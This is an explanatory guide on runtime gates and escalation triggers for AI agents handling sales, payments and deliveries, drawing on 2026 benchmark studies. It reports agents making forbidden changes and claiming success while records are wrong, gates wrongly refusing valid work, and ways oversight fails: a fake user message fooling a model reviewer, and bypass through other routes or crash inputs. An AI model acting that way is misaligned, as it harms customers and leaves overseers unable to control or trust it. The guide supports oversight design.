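| Verdicts | Allow if every condition holds, deny if any fails, review if the confirmation is too vague to check |
| If the check breaks down | No date goes out, and the purchasing team gets an alert |

The three days cover unloading and transport. If q is the number of free chairs, a the day they reach the warehouse and d the promised date, the central part of the rule is

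q ≥ 200 and a + 3 days ≤ d

The agent wants to promise 31 March. The verdict depends on what the manufacturer has confirmed:

| Manufacturer's confirmation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 200 chairs on 24 March | Allow, and reserve the chairs |
| 190 chairs on 24 March | Deny |
| 200 chairs on 24 March, with 30 reserved for another buyer | Deny |
| 200 chairs on 30 March | Deny, because the earliest safe date is 2 April |
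| 200 chairs "towards the end of March" | Review |
| Unknown, because the purchasing system is down | No date goes out |

The gate reads the confirmation from the purchasing system because the agent's account of it may be wrong. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the rule. In *KAIJU* (2026), a design for such gates, the verdict depends on four inputs, and no party controls more than one. For example, company policy determines which tools the agent may use, while each tool's author declares how much impact a call can have.

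Some designs give the gate more verdicts. Paduraru and colleagues let it rewrite an act, for example by reducing an amount to a safe value. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* adds options such as deferring an act or narrowing the agent's powers. Rewriting is risky in a negotiation. If the gate changes an offered date from 31 March to 2 April without telling the agent, the agent may carry on as if it had offered the earlier date. It is safer for the gate to deny the act, give the reason and let the agent propose 2 April itself.

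### Instructions, logs and audits

The widely used benchmark tau2-bench shows the weakness of relying on instructions alone. It tests how an agent handles customer-service requests, given a written policy, a database and a simulated customer. In the airline version, the policy warns twice that the booking tool doesn't check the cancellation rules, according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026). So if the agent tries to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the tool does it.

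Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on these airline tasks. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The agent may then tell the customer that everything went well, and nothing in the conversation record shows the failure.

A log or an audit can reveal an agent's mistake only after the agent has acted. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* identifies seven points at which software can check an agent's work, from forming a plan to sealing the record. The fifth, "action commit", is when a tool call leaves the system. It is the last point at which a company can stop an act rather than undo it.

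A gate should also keep a log. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires a signed record of every decision, including refusals, and requires the platform to make the gate impossible to bypass. If the agent can reach the order system by another route, such as a staff login or a second tool, it can place orders that the gate never checks.

### Where gates belong in a contract

A company can put gates at six or more points in a contract. A wrong refusal does more harm at some of these points than at others.

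| Stage | Act to intercept | Evidence | Cost of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Sending a firm offer or a delivery date | Stock, supplier's confirmation, open commitments | A lost or delayed sale |
| Acceptance | Accepting the buyer's order | Final terms, the agent's limits, credit check | A lost sale |
| Payment | Paying the carrier's €600 invoice | Transport order, carrier's bank details, earlier payments | A late payment, and perhaps no truck next time |
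| Delivery | Releasing the truck | Whether the wholesaler still owes the chairs, the address, the quantity | €180 a day in damages |
| Change | Agreeing a new date or quantity | The current contract, the buyer's authorized contacts | The old terms stay in force |
| Cancellation | Recording that the buyer has released the wholesaler | The list of people who may do so | The chairs ship to a buyer who no longer wants them |

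Before the wholesaler makes a binding promise, a wrong refusal usually loses it no more than a sale, but afterwards it can put the wholesaler in breach. It therefore makes sense to gate promises and acceptances strictly, and to check deliveries early enough to correct a mistake. For example, the wholesaler could run the delivery check on 25 March rather than on the 31st, when the truck is waiting.

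The gate on promises is also the easiest to leave out, because technical designs mostly check tool calls that change a record. An email saying "you'll have the chairs by 31 March" can bind the wholesaler without changing any record. The wholesaler could let the agent send dates only through a form that the gate checks, and scan its other messages for dates, though the scan will miss some, such as "before Easter".

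For payments, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) proposes a gate with several checks. The payment tool must be on a list of permitted tools, the payee must be on a list of permitted payees, and the amount must be within a set range. The payment must also carry an idempotency key, a reference that lets the system recognize a repeat of the same payment. The gate denies everything else, including any request that causes an error.

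A check that blocks payments over €1,000 can let an invalid amount through. Software sometimes produces a special value meaning "not a number", which does not count as more than €1,000, so the payment passes. Allowing a payment only if its amount is a number between €0 and €1,000 avoids the problem.

Some rules concern the order of events, such as inspecting goods before paying for them. A gate that checks each call in isolation can't enforce such rules. In the test set of *ActPlane* (2026), 18 of 38 rules covered more than one event. Paduraru and colleagues propose requiring a verification step within a set number of steps before any act with outside effects. Under this requirement, an agent that checked the manufacturer's confirmation a hundred messages earlier would have to check it again.

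### Conditions that no score can outweigh

Some systems add up warning signs and stop an act only if the total is too high. Suppose the wholesaler gives a missing supplier confirmation a weight of 0.45, a new customer 0.30 and an unusual price 0.25, and blocks a sale when the total reaches 0.6. A regular customer orders 200 chairs at the normal price, but the supplier hasn't confirmed. The total is only 0.45, so the agent promises chairs that the wholesaler can't get.

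A mandatory gate blocks any act that fails it, however well the act does on other checks. *Trust Is Not a Score* compares separate mandatory gates with a weighted scoring rule on file changes that a coding agent might propose. The weights and threshold come from a software vendor's example. The scoring rule let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. The gates let through none of them but blocked 2 of 87 harmless changes.

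The paper also proves that, if each warning is either on or off, the scoring rule gives the same verdicts as mandatory gates exactly when its threshold is no higher than its smallest weight. In the chair example, that means a threshold of 0.25 or lower, at which any single warning blocks the sale and the weights no longer affect the verdict.

The gates' perfect result was not repeated on new cases. A model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates, and the gates let through 35 of the 79 bad changes. Excluding flaws in the test and faults that the gates weren't meant to catch, the gates still missed 16 of 62. The best-tuned scoring rule missed exactly the same cases because it relied on the same checks. Even a mandatory gate can't catch a fault that no check covers, such as a delivery address that the buyer left last year.

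### Fixed rules

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline tasks as short programs. Each program reads the proposed tool call and the booking database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. With the gates, GPT-4o mini got 42.0% of runs right, up from 29.6%. A repeat with three times as many runs showed almost the same gain. The chance of getting a task right in all five of five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

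The gates also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.2, which improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is less certain because the researchers didn't repeat it, but the gates did reject an attempted change by GPT-5.2 in 43 of 250 runs. Better models therefore reduce the need for gates without removing it.

Reddy and colleagues then checked whether each block was right. Their audit included a fifth gate that they had tried but left out of the set of four.

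| Gate | Blocks | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy fares (left out) | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It was especially useful in a task where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation, because the gate checks the booking record instead of relying on what the customer says. Agents succeeded in all 16 runs with the gate and in at most 1 of 16 without it. The baggage gate was nearly always wrong, but it was in the set that produced the 42.0%, so a company that looked only at the overall score would have kept it.

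Gates add little where the tool already enforces the policy. In tau2-bench's retail tasks, where the tools reject many forbidden requests, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The drop may be due to chance, but a coding error in one gate also blocked valid retries. The airline gains may be overstated because Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested their gates on the same 50 tasks.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports better results for another rule-based airline gate. The gate would have blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's reference answers, and 100 conversations with the gate contained no forbidden changes. The researchers used the gate's own rules to look for violations, so the second result shows that the gate enforced its rules, but not that the rules were complete.

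*NOMOS* (2026) looks for bad rules before they do harm by replaying each rule on past runs that succeeded without it and counting the calls the rule would have refused. The worst airline rule, which requires the customer's confirmation before a booking, would have refused 5 of 6 calls. The wholesaler could test its delivery-date gate the same way on last year's on-time orders. It should review each refusal individually, because some of those orders may have arrived on time by luck.

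Writing the rules takes some work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers the retail, airline and telecom policies of tau2-bench with 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of each policy that software can enforce when a tool is called, so they leave out questions such as whether a customer's complaint is reasonable.

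### Model reviewers and human approval

A language model can review acts that depend on what somebody meant. If a buyer writes "the grey ones would do too", a program can't easily determine whether the buyer has accepted a substitute. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a model that reads the whole conversation before any call that changes a record. If it blocks the call, it also sends the agent instructions for fixing the problem.

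A model is a poor substitute for a program when the rules and facts are already clear. Canale gave three models 300 invented company projects to review at checkpoints such as legal, security and procurement. A review counted as correct only if the decision, the reasons and the supporting evidence all met the requirements.

| Reviewer | Correct reviews | Projects with every review correct |
|---|---|---|
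| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.2% | 24.7% |
| Ordinary program | 100% | 100% |

The program had the rules and facts in a form it could process directly, so its score doesn't measure how it would handle a badly worded email. The models had the same rules and facts and still made mistakes, which added up over a project's several reviews.

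Text can also mislead a model reviewer. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a research system in which a model scored each tool call for harm and halted any call that scored 3 or more out of 10. When testers added a fake message from the user, the average score for a harmful act fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs scored below the threshold. A buyer could try this by writing "your sales director has already approved this" in an order. A model reviewer should therefore be able to block an act or ask for a review, but not to allow an act that a fixed rule forbids.

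A person can handle cases nobody planned for and can have the authority to make exceptions. But people are slow and expensive, and they tend to get the hardest cases. Canale calculates that if a company sends 20% of its cases to people, and those cases take twice the average time, people keep 40% of the work. If the new process also makes each of those cases take 50% longer, they keep 60%.

A person's approval can go out of date even if the terms of the deal stay the same. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, an approval lapses if the evidence or the rules change before the act, but not if the reviewer goes off duty. For example, if the manufacturer reduces its confirmation from 200 chairs to 150, a manager's earlier approval of the sale should no longer count.

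No reviewer, whether a model or a person, can make up for missing evidence. Canale proves this with two versions of a project whose 26 Word documents contain identical text. In one version the supplier has passed its background check and the project can go ahead, and in the other it hasn't. The result of the check appears only in a separate data file. A reviewer who sees only the Word documents has to give both versions the same answer, so one answer will be wrong.

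### A test of gates in 2,160 conversations

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how much damage missing evidence can do. The study used 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from tau2-bench. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, tried each task three times with no gates and three times under each of three gate settings, for 2,160 conversations.

Im sorted the conversations by whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

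| | The agent made a change | The agent made no change |
|---|---|---|
| The task called for a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| The task called for no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

A "correct action" here may still have the wrong content, so an agent that changes the wrong item in an order has taken a correct action if the task called for a change.

Without gates, the agents made premature commitments in 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%). Of these, 58 were in the 300 airline conversations (19.3%) and 2 were in the 240 retail conversations (0.8%). The two models did about equally badly. The airline policy has many conditions for refusing a request, and the tasks are designed to tempt agents into ignoring them, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often a company's ordinary transactions would go wrong.

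The gates were cumulative:

- With verification, GPT-4.1 mini checks the evidence before each change. If the check fails, the system records this and makes the change anyway.
- With correction added, the agent hears the objection and gets up to two more attempts. The last attempt goes through even if it fails the check.
- With safe termination added, the system blocks a change that still fails and hands the conversation to a person.

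Only safe termination can stop a change, so only the full set works as an execution gate. The other two settings provide only a log and a second opinion.

The full set of gates didn't significantly reduce premature commitments. On the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 mini made a premature commitment only without gates in 11 cases and only with them in 4. For GPT-4.1, there were 9 of each. In retail, GPT-4.1 seemed to do worse with gates, with 17 runs going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. After Im corrected for the number of comparisons, all of these differences could have been due to chance.

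To find out why the retail results had worsened, Im traced two of the failed conversations. The model that checked each change saw only the 20 most recent messages, cut to 800 characters each. If these came to more than 6,000 characters in total, it saw only the last 8 messages.

In one conversation, a customer made a valid request to change an order. The agent could change only pending orders, and the database listed this one as pending. But the status came 950 characters into the tool's reply, so the checker never received it. The checker rejected the change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed that the order was pending, and the system ended the conversation without making the change.

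In the other conversation, the customer had proved their identity at the start, but the shortened version left those messages out, so the checker reported that nobody had verified the customer. After three rejections the agent gave up, although the customer was entitled to the cancellation and return they had asked for.

In retail, 59.4% of the tools' replies were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in the airline tasks. The defect could therefore explain why gates seemed to do more harm in retail, but Im didn't measure how much of the difference it caused. Im also didn't fix the defect or rerun the test, so the study doesn't show how well these gates would work with complete evidence.

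Reddy and colleagues' gates did much better on the same airline tasks. The main reason is probably that they were programs that read the database directly, while Im's checker was a small model that read cut-down messages, but the two studies also used different agents and measured different outcomes. A company that builds a gate should first test whether the gate receives the facts it needs to decide.

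### Models as judges of finished conversations

Im also tested whether a model can spot the errors afterwards. Many companies now assume it can when they use one to monitor their agents. GPT-4.1 mini read each conversation and passed or failed it. When it graded a conversation twice, it gave the same result 98.2% of the time. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with the correct one, and GPT-4.1 mini agreed with it only 56.2% of the time. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed.

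Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 premature commitments and 55 conversations that were entirely correct. Im gave all 120 conversations to three models, each with and without the airline's or retailer's policy.

| Judge | Premature commitments passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
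| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The smaller models missed most of the forbidden changes whether or not they had the policy. The conversations with these changes usually ended politely, with the customer getting what they wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy caught all 11 forbidden changes but also marked 40 of the 55 correct conversations as failures, so the policy had made it stricter but no better at distinguishing correct conversations from incorrect ones.

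The simple rule checks only whether the task called for a change and whether one happened. It did well partly because it was given the correct answer to the first question. A business can sometimes supply that answer itself, for example by stating that a request to cancel a non-refundable ticket should never lead to a cancellation. The rule does not check whether a change was the right one. The labellers found 53 conversations where the agent had made the wrong decision about changing something, and the rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent had made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

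The two human reviewers also found it hard to judge whether the agent had followed the policy. They agreed in only 65% of the conversations at first, and in 74% after meeting to settle the criteria. The reviewers were Im and a colleague, so outsiders might have disagreed more. A policy that two careful readers interpret differently needs rewriting before it becomes a gate.

### When the contract requires the blocked act

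A gate can only stop an act, not make one happen. If the agent never books a truck, the delivery gate has nothing to check, and the wholesaler misses the deadline even though every gate works. If the agent does book the truck and the gate wrongly stops the booking, the gate causes the breach. In the two retail conversations that Im traced, the agent likewise failed to carry out valid requests.

A correct block can also leave the work undone. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted way to help the customer and so failed all five runs. In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, only the customer can take some of the necessary steps, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out, and no gate on the agent can make those steps happen.

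A company therefore needs a separate check for acts that must happen. Paduraru and colleagues propose counting the unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and retries, and raising an alarm if the count hasn't fallen after a set number of steps. The wholesaler could use its obligation register for this. If the register lists a truck that the agent must book by 25 March, a program can look for the booking that evening and alert the logistics team if it isn't there. The same check would find a delivery that a gate had blocked.

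The company also has to decide whether to let a call through when a gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues' gates let it through, to avoid wrong refusals. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* denies it, because an attacker could otherwise get past the gate by sending input that crashes it. *Trust Is Not a Score* also denies the call, but acknowledges that doing so can cause harm, such as delayed medical care.

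When a gate can't complete a check on a contract, whether the act should go ahead depends on the act. Suppose the register goes down on the afternoon of 31 March, just before the truck leaves, and the gate can't check whether the buyer has cancelled. If 1% of buyers cancel and a wasted round trip costs €1,200, sending the truck has an expected cost of €12. Holding it costs €180 for the first day, so the wholesaler should send it. A payment to an unfamiliar bank account should wait, because the money may never come back.

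### When a gate pays for itself

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 acts, of which 2% are wrong and would cost €2,000 each. A gate catches 80% of the wrong ones. Each check costs €1, and each valid act that the gate blocks costs €300 in staff time and lost business.

- The gate catches 16 of the 20 wrong acts, which saves €32,000.
- The checks cost €1,000, which leaves €31,000.
- At €300 each, that pays for about 103 wrong refusals.

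There are 980 valid acts, so the gate pays for itself only while it wrongly blocks fewer than about 10.5% of them. In general, if p is the share of acts that are wrong, L the loss from each, c the share of them that the gate catches, k the cost of a check and B the cost of a wrong refusal, the highest share of valid acts it can afford to block is

f = (p × c × L − k) / ((1 − p) × B)

The result depends heavily on the inputs:

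| Change to the example | Highest affordable share of wrong refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
| Only 0.8% of acts are wrong, as in Im's retail tasks | 4.0% |
| The gate catches 40% of wrong acts | 5.1% |
| A person does each check, at €20 | 4.1% |
| Each wrong refusal costs €1,800, the most the wholesaler can owe for late chairs | 1.8% |

The last row is another reason to be strict about promises and careful about blocking deliveries, because a gate that is worth having before the sale can lose money after it, even if it doesn't make more mistakes.

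Adding gates quickly uses up the allowance for blocking valid acts. If an act has to pass ten gates, and each independently blocks 2% of valid acts, together they block about 18%. If the whole set of checks costs €1, the allowance is only 13.3%, even if the set catches every wrong act.

At the same prices, a correct block saves €2,000 and a wrong one costs €300, so at least 13% of a gate's blocks must be correct for it to break even, before counting the cost of the checks. Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate made 42 blocks, of which 2 were correct, so it would have saved €4,000 and cost €12,000.

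In this example, none of the six model judges in Im's study would save more than it cost as a gate. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy would save €40 per act by catching every error, but blocking 73% of valid acts would cost about €214. The comparison is rough, because the judges read finished conversations and some of the 55 correct ones were refusals. Still, the gap is large enough that the wholesaler should test a model on valid orders before letting it block any.

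The €300 is the hardest figure to estimate. A wrong act usually leads to a complaint or an invoice, but a buyer who never gets a delivery date may order the chairs from somebody else without complaining.

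## Escalation triggers: when a decision must go to a person

When a gate stops the agent from accepting a €25,000 order for desks, the customer still needs an answer, so an escalation trigger sends the decision to a person. Some triggers must also fire when the agent has proposed nothing, because a missed delivery can cost as much as a bad order.

### What a trigger has to specify

An escalation trigger needs a condition, a recipient, a message, a deadline for the answer and a default that applies if nobody answers. The instruction "Ask if you're unsure" includes only a vague condition.

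The person who receives an escalation has to be able to make the decision. *Trust Is Not a Score* requires a company to name the responsible role, its credentials and a response deadline, and to keep track of the reviewer's queue. A named reviewer who has no time to answer doesn't satisfy the requirement. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) adds that escalation is ineffective if the person lacks context or expertise. The message should therefore state the decision, the options and their costs, the evidence, the time limit and what happens by default if no one responds. If the message is only "Order 4471 needs approval", the manager has to find all of this out.

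The wholesaler might set up its triggers like this:

| Condition | Example | Recipient | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value above the limit | An order for €25,000 of desks | Sales manager | 4 working hours | Tell the customer that the order isn't accepted yet |
| Irreversible act | A payment to a new bank account | Finance manager | Same day | Ask a deputy, then hold the payment |
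| Low confidence | An order for "the usual chairs" from a buyer of two models | The buyer's account manager | 1 day | Ask the buyer |
| Outside scope | The buyer wants the chairs assembled on site | Head of sales | 2 days | Decline for now |
| Conflicting instructions | Sales wants an order shipped and credit control wants it held | Operations director | 1 day | Prepare the truck and ask the director's deputy |
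| Complaint | The buyer reports ten damaged chairs | Customer service manager | 1 day | Acknowledge it and ask the manager's deputy |
| Threatened deadline | The manufacturer will be late | Purchasing manager | 2 days | Ask a deputy, then use a fallback the company has already approved |

As with split orders, a value trigger should add up the value of related acts. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination in a company where transfers of $5,000 need two approvals. Their rule flags three or more transfers that are each below the limit but together reach it. The third transfer meets that test, but in their worked example the system steps in only at the fifth, after four transfers totaling $19,200 have gone through. A company that copies the rule should test which transfer it stops.

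An act can be irreversible in law even if the software can undo it. If the wholesaler accepts an order and then deletes its record, it still owes the chairs. If every irreversible act went to a person, the agent could not accept any order on its own, so the trigger needs an exception for acts that are within the agent's limits and have passed their gates.

Confidence doesn't give an agent authority to act outside its scope. The agent may be 99% sure that the buyer wants assembly but have no authority to sell that service. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) scores authority separately from confidence and calls for escalation when authority is too weak or when two authorities conflict. Such a conflict should go to someone who ranks above both sides.

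A complaint should trigger escalation because the agent's own records rarely show defective work. The agent can collect photographs and confirm receipt of the complaint, but a person should decide whether to admit fault.

Ordinary software can check most of these conditions. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) instead have the agent consult written rules before each consequential act and escalate if the act is prohibited, irreversible or uncertain. They acknowledge that the model's answer may vary from run to run. This kind of trigger is also as vulnerable to misleading messages as a model reviewer at a gate.

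### How sure the agent has to be

A low-confidence trigger needs a number. Suppose p is the agent's chance of being right, a mistake costs the company M, and asking a person costs A. Acting costs (1 − p) × M on average, so the agent should ask whenever

p < 1 − A / M

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimizes the expected cost if the agent estimates p accurately. If a review costs €20 and a mistake costs €200, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. For a €2,000 mistake, the threshold is 99%.

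Near a deadline, the cost of asking in the formula includes the cost of delay. If asking would delay the chairs by a day, it costs €200 (€20 for the review and €180 in damages), and the threshold for a €2,000 mistake falls to 90%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded decisions about hotel bookings, loans, offensive comments and films to see what thresholds the models use in practice. Each model predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or ask a person. The researchers also told it how reliable the prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then estimated the prediction accuracy at which each model would ask half the time.

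| Model | Accuracy at which it asks half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means the model would usually ask a person even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicts its threshold. For example, if a company replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, its agent could stop asking about many decisions even though the instructions haven't changed. Newer models will have different thresholds, so the company has to measure the threshold again each time it changes models.

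Without the accuracy statement, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but this average hid large errors. Its estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan cases and 27 points too high on one group of comments.

The researchers then told two models that a mistake was four times as bad as asking, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for acting. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and asking.

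| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training on worked examples raised Qwen3.5-9B's score to 100%, even on the film decisions, which weren't in the training examples. Without the accuracy statement, its score fell to about 84% because it made up the missing figure. So the training taught the model to apply the formula, which a short program could also do. The company still has to supply the accuracy figure, for instance from last year's orders of the same kind.

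### When the agent proposes nothing

Many designs combine three of these conditions. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, has the agent escalate an act if its confidence is too low, the act is irreversible, or the cost is over budget:

escalate if p < threshold, or the act is irreversible, or cost > limit

This rule works for the desks but fails in a version of the chair contract where the wholesaler has no stock and buys all 200 chairs from a manufacturer. On 17 March the manufacturer writes that it is running late and the chairs won't reach the buyer until 7 April. The agent files the email and does nothing else. Like a gate, the rule can only check an act that the agent proposes, so it never runs, and the chairs arrive seven days late.

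The remedy is a trigger that starts from what the wholesaler owes. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that a system track outstanding commitments alongside the work in progress, so that a failure leads to coordination with the people involved. The obligation register already has the due date, so a program only needs to work out when a warning would come too late:

latest warning = due date − time to remedy − time for a person to answer

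Replacement chairs from another supplier take nine days to reach the buyer. They cost €900 more than the original order, which the wholesaler can cancel. The purchasing manager must approve the extra cost and answers within two days. The warning must therefore come by 20 March, which is 31 March minus nine days for delivery and two for approval.

If the wholesaler simply waits for the original chairs, it owes seven days of damages, or €1,260. The cost of replacing them depends on when the warning goes out:

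| Warning | Manager's answer | Replacement arrives | Damages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 19 March | 28 March | €0 | €900 |
| 20 March | 22 March | 31 March | €0 | €900 |
| 21 March | 23 March | 1 April | €180 | €1,080 |
| 22 March | 24 March | 2 April | €360 | €1,260 |
| 24 March | 26 March | 4 April | €720 | €1,620 |

A warning on 21 March comes too late for the deadline to be met, but replacing the chairs is still cheaper than waiting. On 24 March, waiting is €360 cheaper. The manager may still prefer the replacement, because the table doesn't include the buyer's annoyance or any right the buyer has to end the contract.

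The agent should send the warning on 17 March, as soon as it has the information. The 20 March date matters most if the manufacturer says nothing. On that day a program should check whether the manufacturer has confirmed that it is on schedule, and warn the manager if it hasn't.

The two days allowed for an answer should be a time the manager nearly always meets, not the average. If one answer in ten takes four days, the safe date becomes 18 March. If 20 March were a Friday and the manager worked only on weekdays, the warning would also have to go out by the 18th to get an answer before the weekend.

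Each remedy also has its own deadline. If the buyer takes a day to reply, a request for more time can be sent as late as 28 March. But if the agent sends its first warning that day, it will be too late to replace the chairs on time.

Sometimes the news is only that the chairs may be late. If late chairs would arrive on 7 April, paying €900 to avoid €1,260 in damages makes sense only when the chance of delay is above 71%. The manager can use that figure to decide whether to pay, but the warning should go out at a much lower probability, since reading it takes a few minutes.

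The program should forecast each obligation separately. Marín and Chaudhary combine several measures of an agent's behaviour into one score and estimate when the score will reach zero. In one example, they estimate from the score that 1,219 operations remain, but one of the measures would cross its own limit after 181. A wholesaler that monitors only its average punctuality could miss a problem with the chairs in the same way.

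### When nobody answers

Escalation is harder when the approver is away. Suppose a supplier's €8,000 invoice is due on Monday, and the finance manager must approve the payment because the invoice gives a new bank account. If the manager is away until Thursday, holding the payment avoids the risk of sending money to the wrong account, but the supplier is paid late.

If 2% of invoices with a new account are fraudulent, paying an €8,000 invoice today has an expected cost of €160. Holding the money for three days costs about €47, which is €40 for paying late plus interest at 10% a year. If the supplier also stops deliveries until it is paid, and this makes the wholesaler late on another contract at €180 a day, holding costs €540 more.

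| Default | Supplier keeps delivering | Supplier stops delivering until paid |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | €160 | €160 |
| Hold until Thursday | €47 | €587 |
| Pay €2,000 and hold the rest | €85 | €85 if this satisfies the supplier, €625 if not |

Finding someone who can decide is better than either holding the payment or making a capped one. Holding is the cheapest default if only the late fee is at stake. The capped payment is worth making only if it keeps the goods coming, because it risks some of the money and the rest is still late.

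A deputy can approve the whole payment on time if the company has named one in advance and the deputy sees the same evidence the manager would see. The deputy should be especially careful with a new bank account, since a fraudster may have timed the request for a day when the manager was away.

Asking the supplier for more time can also work. If the supplier agrees in writing to be paid on Thursday, the payment isn't late, but silence doesn't extend the deadline. Somebody should call the number already on file, not the one on the invoice, so that the call can also confirm the new account.

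*Trust Is Not a Score* never lets a missed review count as approval. Under that rule, the agent can still make a capped payment if the company authorized it beforehand, because the agent is then using authority it already has. The company might have the agent contact the deputy in the morning and the supplier at noon, then either make the capped payment or hold the payment just before the bank's cut-off.

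The deadline formula would have prevented most of this. With one day for the bank transfer and two for an answer, the request should have gone out at least three days before the due date.

### Whether an agent may loosen its own threshold

Designers disagree about whether a system that cuts an agent's limit after a mistake, say from €20,000 to €5,000, may also restore the limit automatically.

The case for automatic recovery is that restrictions cost money and people forget to lift them. *AgentCap* (2026) gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8. Each anomaly cuts the score by 30%, and each normal outcome raises it by 1% of the gap between the score and 1. At the default settings, an agent loses its right to change records after two anomalies in a row and is isolated after a third.

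A refusal by a gate counts as an anomaly, so a faulty gate could shut down an agent that is working properly. Three wrong blocks in a row from a gate like Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate would be enough. There needs to be a way to reinstate an agent that was shut down by mistake.

After one anomaly, the score takes 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8. An agent that performs 200 acts a day would recover that score in less than half a day, perhaps before anyone had looked into the cause. The outcomes may also be irrelevant, since 79 correct stock enquiries are little evidence that the agent can be trusted with an €18,000 sale.

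*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tested automatic recovery in a simulation. When trust fell suddenly, its method restricted authority at once and later began restoring it 37.5% sooner than a rule that treated falls and rises alike. But when the same decline was gradual, the restriction didn't take effect, and too much authority remained for most of the decline. The simulation contained no actual agent, so it can't show how often either kind of decline happens in practice.

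Marín and Chaudhary argue that recovery from a violation should mean escalating to a person. Their automatic controller may tighten a threshold, leave it unchanged or stop the agent, but it may loosen a threshold only when a person tells it to. They are responding to Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts. According to *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), these contracts combine preconditions, invariants, governance policies and recovery mechanisms. Marín and Chaudhary take recovery in such a system to mean relaxing a threshold after a violation. Their objection doesn't apply to other kinds of recovery, such as retrying a step or undoing a change.

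They object to relaxation because an attacker can exploit it. Suppose the wholesaler's system raises its threshold for unusual orders after ten false alarms. A dishonest buyer could send ten odd but harmless orders and then an eleventh that the old threshold would have caught.

Marín and Chaudhary also argue that the harm from too much restriction is reversible, while too little can cause permanent harm. This is a good argument about payments and acceptances, but it is weaker once the wholesaler owes a delivery, because too much restriction can then cause a missed deadline, which can't be undone either. They admit that their controller can't correct excessive restriction, and they haven't tested it on real or simulated data.

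The system can also loosen thresholds more slowly, through an algorithm that learns from past results. The algorithm penalizes a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly, which is an odd choice for a system meant to prevent anomalies and seems likely to favour looser thresholds.

In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a skill loses autonomy automatically when people have to correct too much of its work, and regains it only with a person's explicit authorization. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) has a similar rule but acknowledges that the person may become complacent. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for managing computer networks, restricts the agent separately for each type of incident. A wholesaler using this approach could stop its agent from making payments but still let it book trucks.

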